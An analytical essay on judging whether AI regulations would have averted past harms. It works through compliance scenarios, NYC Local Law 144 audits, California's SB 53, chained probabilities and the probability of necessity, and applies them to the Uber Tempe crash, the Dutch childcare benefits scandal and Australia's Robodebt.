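- Typical compliance: the party does what similar organisations have actually done under similar rules.
- Minimal compliance: the party does the least that its lawyers could defend.

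For the invented welfare agency, a rule might require testing the software before use and having a person check each decision. Under full compliance, the agency tries the software on several thousand old cases, finds the error and does not launch, so the verdict is "prevented". Under minimal compliance, it runs the supplier's own test data and gives each caseworker a minute per file. The caseworkers approve nearly everything, so the verdict is "no effect". Under typical compliance, the verdict depends on evidence about similar agencies. If their caseworkers usually notice a pattern of errors after some months, the verdict is "detected sooner".

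If most organisations ignore a law, typical compliance is the worst of the three levels rather than the middle one, because ignoring a law is worse than complying minimally.

It is worth testing a rule under full, typical and minimal compliance. If it fails under full compliance, stricter enforcement will not fix it. If it fails only under minimal compliance, it has a loophole that a redraft might close. The result under typical compliance is the closest to a forecast, but analysts tend to skip this test because it requires data.

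### How employers responded to Local Law 144

Local Law 144 has unusually good data. Employers that use covered software must have an independent auditor check it every year for race and sex bias, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the software. The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employer that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum.

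For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if applying for jobs, spending up to half an hour on each, in October and November 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also could not see notices that employers sent only after someone applied.

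The compliance rate could be as low as 5 per cent, if the law covered every employer, or far higher if it covered few. Each employer decides for itself whether its software falls under the law, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, uses no such software, or has decided that its software is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they and Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

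Gerchick and colleagues later found more audits, 116 up to November 2024, in 44 reports, and these covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. They also found that many audits lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants, and that software that seemed to pass the 0.8 test could fail it, depending on what the missing data were.

Published results look suspiciously good. In *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall short. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers with bad results have an incentive to withhold them, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation, while publishing the audit could help someone win a much larger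 discrimination case. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, and nobody outside the company knows whether it also stopped using the software. The check required by Tetlock and Belkin's last criterion is therefore inconclusive.

Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible, covering the law's first two years. DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software never reached the department. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that researchers had already identified those companies as having published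 audits. The companies were therefore probably among the more obedient employers in the city.

The sources disagree about the department's powers. *Null Compliance* describes a law that relies on complaints and gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely used it. This disagreement hardly affects a verdict under typical compliance, since a power that is rarely used deters about as little as one that doesn't exist, but it matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to amend the law or replace its enforcers.

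The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. An analyst testing the law on an incident from 2027 might assume only slightly better enforcement than in 2024.

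In the table, an invented employer in the city uses software that passes 40 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women, an impact ratio of 0.7.

| Assumption | What the employer does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Has the software audited, posts the ratio of 0.7 and tells applicants | Detected sooner, medium confidence |
| Typical | Probably posts nothing | No effect, medium confidence |
| Minimal | Gives the score no more weight than the interview, so the law no longer applies | No effect, high confidence |

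Even with full compliance, the incident can't be rated "prevented", because the law lets the employer keep using the software. To justify that rating, an analyst must argue that the employer would have dropped the software for fear of being sued, and show why. Under minimal compliance, women may gain slightly if the score really does count for less, but the law's audit never takes place.

These figures should not be applied to frontier AI laws. Local Law 144 applies to a very large number of employers that nobody is watching closely, while the state frontier laws apply to a handful of famous companies that will find it harder to pretend they are not covered.

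### Laws that bind a company to its own policy

California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois require a large developer to follow a safety framework that it largely writes itself. The analyst therefore has to test both the statute and the framework, each in the version that applied on the day of the incident. California gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it, so the framework on the website may not be the one staff were following at the time.

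Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, sets out the main criticism in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. The law does not say how good a framework has to be. A company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it thinks the risk unimportant, and it can drop a promise by publishing a new version of its framework. The law does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it finds in a model already in use. Nobody systematically checks compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

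*California's Disclosure Gambit*, from Stanford Law School, similarly complains that companies must describe what they do without having to show that it works. It argues that financial disclosure rules did not prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels have not ended obesity. The comparison is a bit unfair, because few people expected labels to end obesity, and a disclosure law can reduce a harm without eliminating it.

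The defence is that a published promise is worth more than a private one. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that SB 53 makes developers legally accountable for their commitments and lets outside experts criticise them. Anyone can also compare companies' frameworks to see which company promises the least, and a company may not want to come last. The frameworks may also help legislators work out what a good standard would be, which they do not yet know.

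Some safety frameworks are specific enough to enforce and test, and others are not. A court could enforce the promise "We will not release a model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons unless these four safeguards are working," and an analyst could test it. Neither is possible with "We will take appropriate measures." SB 53 may allow both wordings.

The criticism also shows why it matters which version of a law is tested. Americans for Responsible Innovation called New York's RAISE Act the better model because the bill the legislature had passed required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models posing unreasonable risks. Lawmakers later rewrote the Act to resemble California's law. An analyst who relied on that comparison would test New York's law for a duty it no longer contains.

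For these laws, the compliance assumption has to cover both what the company would have promised and whether it would have kept the promise. Under minimal compliance, the company writes a vague framework and follows it faithfully, and the verdict will nearly always be "no effect" or "reported only". For incidents since January 2026, the frameworks published under California's law show what the company actually promised. For earlier incidents, the best available guess is the company's voluntary policy at the time. That policy probably overstates what the company would have promised under the law, because a company may promise less once a state can fine it for falling short. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause in the month after California's law took effect. The timing alone is not evidence of its motive, and the company's stated reason was that stopping alone would do little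 good while its competitors carried on.

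## Tracing the steps from a legal duty to an averted harm

A legal duty prevents harm only if someone complies with it and several later steps also succeed. The analyst divides this sequence into six questions and asks each one assuming that the answer to the previous one was yes.

1. Was the system in scope?
2. Was the duty triggered in time? A duty to report a death cannot prevent that death.
3. Would the firm have complied? The compliance assumption supplies this answer.
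4. Would compliance have revealed the danger? A firm can run an honest test and still miss the fault.
5. Would someone have acted on it? That person needs the authority to act and enough time.
6. Would the action have stopped the harm, rather than moved it to another system? An agency that drops one faulty program may buy another with the same fault.

Some rules directly require a safeguard, such as a speed limit for test vehicles. Nobody has to discover anything for these rules to work, so the analyst can skip questions 4 and 5.

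The verdict is "no effect" if the answer to any of the first four questions is no. It is "reported only" if compliance would have shown a regulator the danger but nobody would have stopped it, and "prevented" if all six answers are yes. Where harm builds up over months, the analyst also asks whether the action would have ended it earlier. If so, the verdict is "detected sooner".

### Multiplying the steps

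Few of the answers are certain, so the analyst gives each a probability and multiplies them:

P(harm averted) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

Suppose the six probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Multiplying them in order gives 90, 72, 50, 30, 21 and finally 17 per cent, which is the chance that the rule would have worked. An analyst who read down the list would probably conclude that it would have worked, because each step is more likely than not. For six equally likely steps to give even odds overall, each would need a probability of about 0.89.

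The same numbers give a probability for each verdict. The danger comes to light in 30 per cent of cases, and someone averts the harm in 17 per cent. In the 13 per cent where the danger comes to light but no one averts the harm, the verdict is "reported only" if a regulator is among those who would have learned of the danger. In the remaining 70 per cent, the verdict is "no effect".

Nobody knows such probabilities to the nearest tenth. If each could be 0.1 higher or lower, the result could range from 7 to 36 per cent, with the extremes occurring when all the errors go in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel out, and the result would fall between about 12 and 23 per cent nine times out of ten. The wider range is safer to use, because an analyst who is too optimistic about one step is probably too optimistic about the others.

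Two mistakes push the result too low. One is to ignore the word "given" in question 5. Suppose half of all firms are diligent, with a 0.9 chance of complying and a 0.9 chance of acting on what they find, and half are careless, with a 0.3 chance of each. Both chances average 0.6 across all firms, and multiplying these averages gives 36 per cent. The true figure is 45 per cent, because the firms that comply are mostly diligent and so also tend to act. The right probability for question 5 is therefore 0.75, which is 0.45 divided by 0.6.

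The other mistake is to divide the chain into too many steps. People are reluctant to give any step a probability above about 0.9, and six steps at 0.9 give 53 per cent, while twelve give 28 per cent. An analyst who wants a low number can get one just by adding steps. When a step is split, the probabilities of its parts should multiply to the original probability.

Multiplying the steps together also covers only one way the rule can avert harm. A firm that gives up a risky product to avoid the paperwork has averted the harm without revealing any danger. The analyst has to estimate that effect separately.

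### When several duties apply

A law usually contains several duties, and any one of them might have averted the harm. If three duties each had an independent 17 per cent chance of averting it, the chance that at least one would have worked is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43 per cent.

Duties in the same law are rarely independent. If the system is out of scope, they all fail, and a firm that ignores one will probably ignore the rest. Suppose three duties share the first three steps above, which have a combined probability of 0.50, and each then has an independent 0.34 chance of passing the last three. The chance that at least one works is 0.50 × (1 − 0.66³), or about 36 per cent. Adding more duties of this kind cannot raise it above 50 per cent, because the shared steps fail half the time.

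Duties that bind different parties, such as a developer and a road authority, are closer to independent. Before combining any of them, the analyst should check that they are alternatives, meaning that each could avert the harm on its own. A firm's duty to send a report and a regulator's duty to read it must both be met, so their probabilities multiply.

### The but-for test and the probability of necessity

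Courts ask a similar question when they decide whether a defendant caused an injury. Under the but-for test, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. In a civil case, showing that this is more likely than not is usually enough.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the idea a mathematical definition in 1999, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, showed how to estimate it from data. The **probability of necessity** is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a given cause, when both did in fact occur. For a safety rule, the "cause" is the rule's absence:

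PN = P(no harm if the rule had applied, given that there was no rule and harm occurred)

Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps gives an estimate of this probability. At 17 per cent, the missing rule would fail the but-for test. But a legislator need not adopt the court's threshold, because an inexpensive rule that averts one in six such harms may be well worth having.

With data on many cases, there is a shortcut. Suppose 4 per cent of systems cause harm without the rule and 1 per cent with it. The excess-risk formula divides the difference by the higher rate:

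PN = (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.04 = 0.75

If 40 of every 1,000 systems cause harm without the rule and 10 do with it, the rule would have averted 30 of the 40 harms, or 75 per cent. This share reaches 50 per cent when the risk without the rule is twice the risk with it. Tian and Pearl point out that courts have often required a risk to at least double before they hold anyone responsible.

The first of the formula's two assumptions is that nothing else explains the difference between the groups, which statisticians call no confounding. Suppose the firms under the rule were more careful anyway, and the rule would have cut the other firms' rate only from 4 per cent to 3. The probability of necessity for a harm at one of those other firms is then 25 per cent.

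The second assumption, **monotonicity**, is that the rule never causes new harms. If it sometimes does, 75 per cent is only a lower bound. Suppose five of the ten harms under the rule are new, perhaps because staff spent time on forms instead of watching the system. The rule then averted 35 of the original 40 harms, or 88 per cent, although the net reduction is still 30. A rule can therefore have a high probability of necessity and still cause some harm.

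These definitions assume that the circumstances fully determine the outcome. That assumption fits a drug's effect on the body better than it fits whether a manager opens an email. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) extends the theory to outcomes that depend partly on chance. It derives upper and lower limits by replacing monotonicity with a weaker assumption, which here means that the rule does not raise the chance of harm under any given set of circumstances.

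Average rates can also mislead about a particular case. In Tian and Pearl's invented lawsuit, a man has died after choosing to take a drug. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it, so the formula gives a probability of necessity of only 12.5 per cent. But records of people who chose for themselves show that 14 in every 1,000 of the whole population avoided the drug and died. These are all the people who would have died without the drug, so the man who took it would have lived without it, and the probability of necessity is 100 per cent.

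At the same rates, 990 of 1,000 systems cause no harm under the rule, but the rule prevented harm in only 30 of those, about 3 per cent. Tian and Pearl call this the probability of sufficiency, and calculating it requires the same two assumptions. People who study only incidents see the 75 per cent figure, while firms that have never had an accident see the 3 per cent figure and question the need for the rule.

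For most AI rules, nobody has the two rates, because too few firms have worked under the rule for long enough. Analysts therefore have to trace each step from the legal duty to the averted harm. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that their measures are too crude for harms that develop in several stages, where the process between cause and effect matters.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, investigated the crash for twenty months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains evidence that is rarely available for AI incidents, including a timeline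 in tenths of a second.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car, travelling at 44 mph, first detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding her earlier positions at each change, so it never predicts her path correctly |
| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency but suppresses braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because of false alarms |
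| About 1 | The operator, an employee whose job was to take over in an emergency, looks up |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |

The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone, and the NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

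Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. In the autumn of 2017, it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the test software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

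The rule under test combines two of the NTSB's recommendations to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Anyone testing a self-driving system on public roads would have to submit a safety self-assessment. NHTSA would evaluate it and decide whether the safeguards, including operator monitoring, were appropriate. In September 2017, NHTSA had published guidance asking developers for voluntary self-assessments, but it did not evaluate them. The smallest change to the past that would put the rule in place is to make that guidance binding and have NHTSA review the assessments.

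**Scope.** The recommended wording plainly covers Uber's tests, but Uber had disputed the scope of a rule before. In December 2016 it put self-driving cars on San Francisco streets without a permit. California defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person's active control or monitoring. According to Firstpost's *Uber to roll-out its self-driving program in Arizona*, Uber argued that the law didn't apply because its cars needed constant monitoring. The state revoked the cars' registrations. Uber could have made the same argument against a federal rule with a similar definition, so a fair estimate of the probability that the rule would have covered its tests is 0.95.

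**Trigger.** The duty depends on testing, not on an accident, so it could have taken effect before anyone died. It is less certain that the report would have been due in time. With 90 days' notice, Uber's report would have been due in December 2017, after the change to one operator and three months before the crash. With six months' notice, it would have been due within days of the crash. NHTSA can allow much longer. The law firm Covington (2026) describes a seat belt warning rule from early 2025 whose first deadline NHTSA has moved from September 2026 to September 2028. A report takes less work than redesigning a car, so a probability of 0.7 seems reasonable.

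**Compliance.** By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 developers had submitted a voluntary self-assessment, while 62 had permits to test in California. Uber submitted its own in November 2018, eight months after the crash. A compulsory report is harder to avoid, particularly for a famous company testing in several cities, so the estimated chance that Uber would have filed a report of some kind is 0.9. The next question covers how much it would have disclosed.

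**Revealing the danger.** *Regulators, Mount Up* (The Truth About Cars, 2019) quotes an NTSB investigator who said that some voluntary reports "read like marketing brochures". Review can improve thin reports, though. When Pennsylvania began reviewing test plans in 2018, it asked all six applicants for more documents or explanation.

A reviewer in early 2018 would probably not have found the software fault. It would have been much easier to ask how many operators each car had. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). Researchers had known for decades that people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails. Uber also had direct evidence of the problem, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

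Crash statistics would have been less help. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit, emailed seven executives and lawyers five days before the crash to warn that the software was dangerous and the operators badly trained. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes Miller's claim that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". That is hard to reconcile with 37 events in 18 months, unless many of the cars were under manual control or the damage was too slight to count. A report to NHTSA would most likely have used the lower figure. The estimate for this step is 0.6, almost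 all of it because of the weak supervision of operators.

Miller's email shows that knowing about the safety problems was not enough to make Uber act. Miller proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018), but five days later the cars were still running with one. Five days is not long, but the rule would still have had to prevent harm mainly through NHTSA.

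In its reply to the recommendations, NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports compulsory, arguing that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to transparency and safety. An analyst who assumes that NHTSA adopted the rule must therefore assume a somewhat more willing agency, but not one with a settled method and plenty of reviewers. The NTSB also did not specify in its recommendations what would follow from a bad evaluation. Its discussion mentions NHTSA's "approval" of a safety plan, but it recommended only that NHTSA evaluate the reports and reach a view. For these reasons, an estimate of 0.5 is, if anything, too high.

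**Stopping the harm.** The evidence is best at this step. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. A second operator, or a camera that sounded an alarm when the operator looked away, would have made attention much more likely. Neither could guarantee it, and the second operator's main job had been to take notes on a laptop.

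NHTSA might instead have insisted that Uber keep Volvo's emergency braking on. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at close to 43 mph, the system's upper limit for detecting pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, repeated the scenario on a track with a car and a dummy, and the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably. Uber's simulation of its own improved software, which also avoided the crash, should be given no weight here because Uber wrote that software after the crash and the rule would not have made it do so earlier.

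A federal rule would have applied in every state, so Uber could not have avoided it by moving its tests to another state. But Uber was also testing in Toronto and could have shifted more of its driving there. The estimate is 0.75.

| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| Triggered in time | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Uber complies | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Danger revealed | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
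| Someone acts | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Harm stopped | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| **Product** | **3%** | **13%** | **49%** |

These are judgements, and another analyst could defend different ones. On the central figures, the most likely verdict is "no effect", at about 64 per cent, followed by "reported only" at 22 per cent and "prevented" at 13 per cent. "Detected sooner" does not apply, because the harm was a single death that took seconds. Confidence in "no effect" should be medium at most, because "prevented" becomes the most likely verdict on the high figures.

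This is consistent with the NTSB's conclusion, which was that compulsory reports would provide a minimal level of assessment and could help states to legislate, not that they would have saved Herzberg. There has been no opportunity to test the rule since. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives no closure date for either recommendation. Covington reports that in June 2026 NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for self-driving cars, noting safety advocates' concern that a voluntary scheme would not be comprehensive enough.

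The result is sensitive to whether the rule requires approval. If Uber had needed NHTSA's approval before testing, and again before removing a safeguard such as the second operator, the trigger probability would rise to about 0.9 and the chance of action to perhaps 0.85, making the product 29 per cent.

The NTSB also recommended that Arizona require a permit, with experts reviewing each application first. A state that can refuse a permit doesn't need to persuade anyone, so this rule does better on question 5, but it does worse on question 6. When California revoked Uber's registrations in 2016, the company trucked its cars to Arizona the same week. CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016) described Arizona as having no special rules for self-driving cars. As late as June 2019, 21 states had no regulations on such testing. A permit requirement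 in Arizona, strictly applied, might well have saved Herzberg, but Uber could have taken the same cars, with the same single operator, to one of those states.

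## The Dutch benefits scandal and Robodebt tested against later rules

The Tempe crash was over in seconds, so a rule could have helped only by preventing it. The Dutch benefits scandal and Robodebt, the two best-documented welfare scandals, went on for years, and a rule that ended them sooner would have spared many people. But officials in both cases carried on after being warned, so an analyst can't assume that more information would have stopped them.

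### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands introduced its childcare benefit in 2005 and put the tax authority in charge of it. In 2013, amid political alarm about benefit fraud, the authority began using a "risk classification model", software that scored applications for likely inaccuracy and adjusted itself as it processed more cases. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the results, drawing on a parliamentary inquiry and an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority. The tax authority suspended payments to the parents the model selected and demanded more evidence from them, often refusing to say what was missing. It could label a parent a fraudster and reclaim a large sum at once over a missing signature or a late payment.

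One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. According to a case summary from the University of Antwerp, the data protection authority ran a "twin test" on two invented applicants who were identical except that one was not Dutch, and the non-Dutch applicant got the higher risk score. The average repayment demand was €27,500 to €30,000, according to the same summary. EUobserver's *Computer says No* describes a father who had to repay €68,000 without learning why, and who lost his car and, for years, 40 per cent of his salary. Estimates of the number affected range from about 26,000 families to 40,000 people. The scandal became public in 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021.

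The software caused only part of this. The country's highest administrative court repeatedly read Dutch benefits law as not letting the authority reduce its demand when a parent's mistake was small. According to an interview in University of Amsterdam's *Post office scandal and the childcare benefit scandal* (2025), it was standing practice to make parents return the whole benefit if they could not fully prove that they had paid for childcare. The authority also had to show that its fraud checks paid for themselves, which gave it a reason to reclaim money whether or not an accusation was right. Officials also singled out foreigners without using a model. When they suspected about 100 parents of Ghanaian origin in one fraud case, they decided to investigate all 6,047 in the country.

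### Benefits tool or tax tool?

Testing the EU AI Act on this case requires assuming that its high-risk duties, as worded in 2024, had applied when the tax authority launched the model, and that the Netherlands had a regulator ready to enforce them. The model learned from data, so it counts as AI. Whether it was high-risk is less obvious, because a tax authority ran it.

*Error 404*, an article written while the Act was still a draft, warned that tax authorities' systems might not be classed as high-risk. The draft's list of high-risk uses did not mention tax enforcement. The closest entry seemed to be law enforcement, but a recital (an explanatory note at the front of an EU law) said that category did not cover systems meant for administrative purposes. The article objected that tax authorities use the same software to find honest mistakes and crimes, and learn only afterwards which they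 have found.

The final Act kept a recital of this kind, but it excludes tax authorities' administrative systems only from the law enforcement entry. A separate entry for public benefits covers AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues, in *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications*, file the Dutch scandal under this entry, and they are probably right. The gap that *Error 404* describes is real for software that selects income tax returns for audit, but the Dutch model scored benefit claims.

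The system very likely falls within scope, although the tax authority could have argued that its model only picked files for checking and decided nothing. The Act exempts some systems that perform a preparatory task, but not if they profile people, as this one did. The wording of the list also counts against the argument, because the entry on credit scoring expressly excludes fraud detection and the entry on benefits does not.

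The Act's ban on social scoring would be a quicker route, because a ban does not depend on anyone finding a fault and deciding to fix it. Human Rights Watch's *How the EU’s Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net* found it unclear whether the 2021 draft of the ban covered anything beyond a general score that follows a person through life. If it did not, it would have missed Dutch fraud scoring. In Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Ban Social Scoring* (2023), the organisation and two digital rights groups asked legislators to strengthen the ban, citing welfare systems in the Netherlands and four other countries. The final text is still open to dispute. It forbids scoring that leads to treatment disproportionate to a person's behaviour, and a demand for €30,000 over a missing signature looks disproportionate. But the government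 could reply that the score led only to an inspection, and that benefits law set the size of the demand. CAIDP, a policy group, cited the scandal when it advised the Dutch data protection authority on the ban, and urged the authority to leave no loopholes. Until a court or regulator settles the point, a rating of "prevented" by this route warrants low confidence.

### What the high-risk duties would have required

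Amnesty International refers to the tax authority's own programmers, so the authority would probably have had the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

Article 10's duties on data are the most likely to have helped. A provider must examine its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps against them. Nationality was a named input, so finding that problem did not require a sophisticated audit. Bias in the past cases would have been harder to spot, because they partly recorded whom officials had chosen to investigate. A model trained on them could have learned to flag foreigners from other details, even without the nationality field.

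Even if compliance with Article 10 had removed all of the model's bias, it would mostly have changed which families suffered. Suppose the authority could inspect 1,000 families a month, and the biased model chose 400 non-Dutch and 600 Dutch families where a fair one would have chosen 200 and 800. Removing the bias would spare 200 non-Dutch families, but the authority would inspect 200 more Dutch families instead. It would still reclaim everything from any of the 1,000 families that had made a small mistake. Ending the discrimination would have been worth doing for its own sake, but about as many families would have been ruined.

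Article 9, on risk management, requires a provider to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. Benefits law required full repayment, and no change to the model could have softened that demand. A provider could therefore have complied with Article 9 in good faith without addressing the most damaging part of the scheme.

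Accuracy tests would have given confusing results. *Error 404* reports that the models' predictions later proved wrong in 94 per cent of cases. The University of Antwerp describes an error-detection algorithm, separate from the risk scoring, as extremely accurate at finding mistakes. Both can be true because most parents who leave a box blank are not committing fraud. If the authority had defined accuracy as finding mistakes in forms, the software would have passed.

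Article 14 requires a system that people can understand and overrule, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority. The sources disagree about what human checking took place. Amnesty International describes civil servants who saw a risk score but not the reasons for it, while the University of Antwerp says that payments stopped without any official assessing the prediction. If the university is right, the Act would have added a human check. But a caseworker who found the missing signature and applied the law as the courts read it would still have confirmed the demand.

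Article 27 more broadly requires a public body to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must cover who might be harmed, how, and what the body will do if that happens. Amnesty International found that the tax authority made no such assessment. An accurate one would have had to record that a trivial mistake could cost a family tens of thousands of euros. The authority would have sent the results to the regulator and published a summary in an EU database. But Article 27 does not require the regulator to approve the system before it is used, so an authority under pressure to recover money could have described the risk and used the system anyway.

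### The argument over whether the Act would have helped

Legislators later addressed some of Human Rights Watch's criticisms of the 2021 proposal. The proposal placed most duties on providers, so an agency that bought its software would have had few. The final Act added duties for deployers, including the fundamental rights assessment. Human Rights Watch also noted that the proposal omitted an earlier draft's protection against reprisals for staff who overruled a system, and the Act still has no such clause. Providers of benefits software still certify their own systems, which in the Dutch case would have meant the tax authority certifying itself. Rights groups remained dissatisfied at the end of the negotiations (Amnesty International, *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights*, 2024).

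The most serious of these criticisms comes from Human Rights Watch, which argues that checks for biased data do not address the policy a system serves. Its example is an Austrian algorithm that rationed help for jobseekers when budgets were tight. The Dutch case fits this criticism well. The University of Antwerp similarly concludes that automating a flawed process magnifies its flaws.

There is a decent case that the Act would have helped. Parents, journalists and members of parliament could not get meaningful information about the model, or even learn that it existed. The data protection authority published its findings in July 2020, seven years after the launch. A twin test is not difficult once someone knows there is a model to test, and a database entry in 2013 might have prompted one years earlier. Amnesty International's recommendations include a public register of government algorithms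 and a compulsory human rights assessment, and the Act now contains a version of each. But Amnesty wanted the assessment to be binding and to continue throughout a system's use.

Both sides can be right, because they are mostly talking about different harms. The Act's duties are relevant to discrimination in choosing whom to investigate, but have little to do with how much money was then demanded.

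### Robodebt, and whether arithmetic counts as AI

Australia's welfare agency had long compared the earnings people reported with tax office records. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, it removed the human investigators from this process. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the software averaged earnings over a longer period. For example, someone might earn A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no earnings while on benefits for the other half. The software would divide the year's total of A$19,500 evenly and count A$750 as earned in every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits. It would then issue a debt notice, and the person would have to prove it wrong.

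*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that Robodebt raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in November 2019, after it had run for more than three years. The government had to repay or write off A$1.75 billion, and the court approved a further settlement in June 2026 that brought the cost to about A$2.4 billion. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and blamed officials, ministers and watchdogs far more than the software. Tribunals had found against the scheme in about 210 individual cases. The government appealed none of them, because an appeal would have led to a public ruling on the whole method.

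The EU AI Act would not have applied to Robodebt. The Act defines AI systems as ones that infer how to produce their outputs, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. Robodebt's method of dividing total income by the number of fortnights is such a rule. The 2021 proposal for the Act would probably have applied, since Human Rights Watch read its definition as covering rule-based software too. Legislators narrowed that definition before the Act passed.

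Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?*, measured how often this gap matters. They studied 163 automated systems that New South Wales state agencies were using or developing in early 2024. They judged each system's risk under the EU AI Act and under the state's AI Assessment Framework, which agencies must apply to AI that might pose an elevated risk. Separately, they judged whether each system was AI under the EU definition. For 113 of the systems, they could determine both whether the system was AI and its level of risk under the state framework.

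| | AI | Not AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially elevated risk | 20 | 29 | 49 |
| Not elevated risk | 30 | 34 | 64 |

Of the 49 riskier systems, 29 (59 per cent) were not AI. AI was slightly less common among the riskier systems (41 per cent) than among the others (47 per cent), so an official could not usefully judge a system's risk by whether it was AI. The 29 include a decision tree that helps to classify prison inmates and a tool for managing defendants in a drug court programme.

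These counts are rough. The researchers worked from short descriptions, and one person made nearly all the classifications. A second person rechecked the risk classification of 34 systems and agreed on 18, or 53 per cent, where chance alone would give about 33 per cent. The researchers played down most of the disagreements, which often arose because one rater had too little information to decide. Still, a repeat of the study could easily move several systems to different cells. The data also exclude the police. The study did not examine whether any of the 29 systems was badly run, so it measures a gap in the rules rather than harm.

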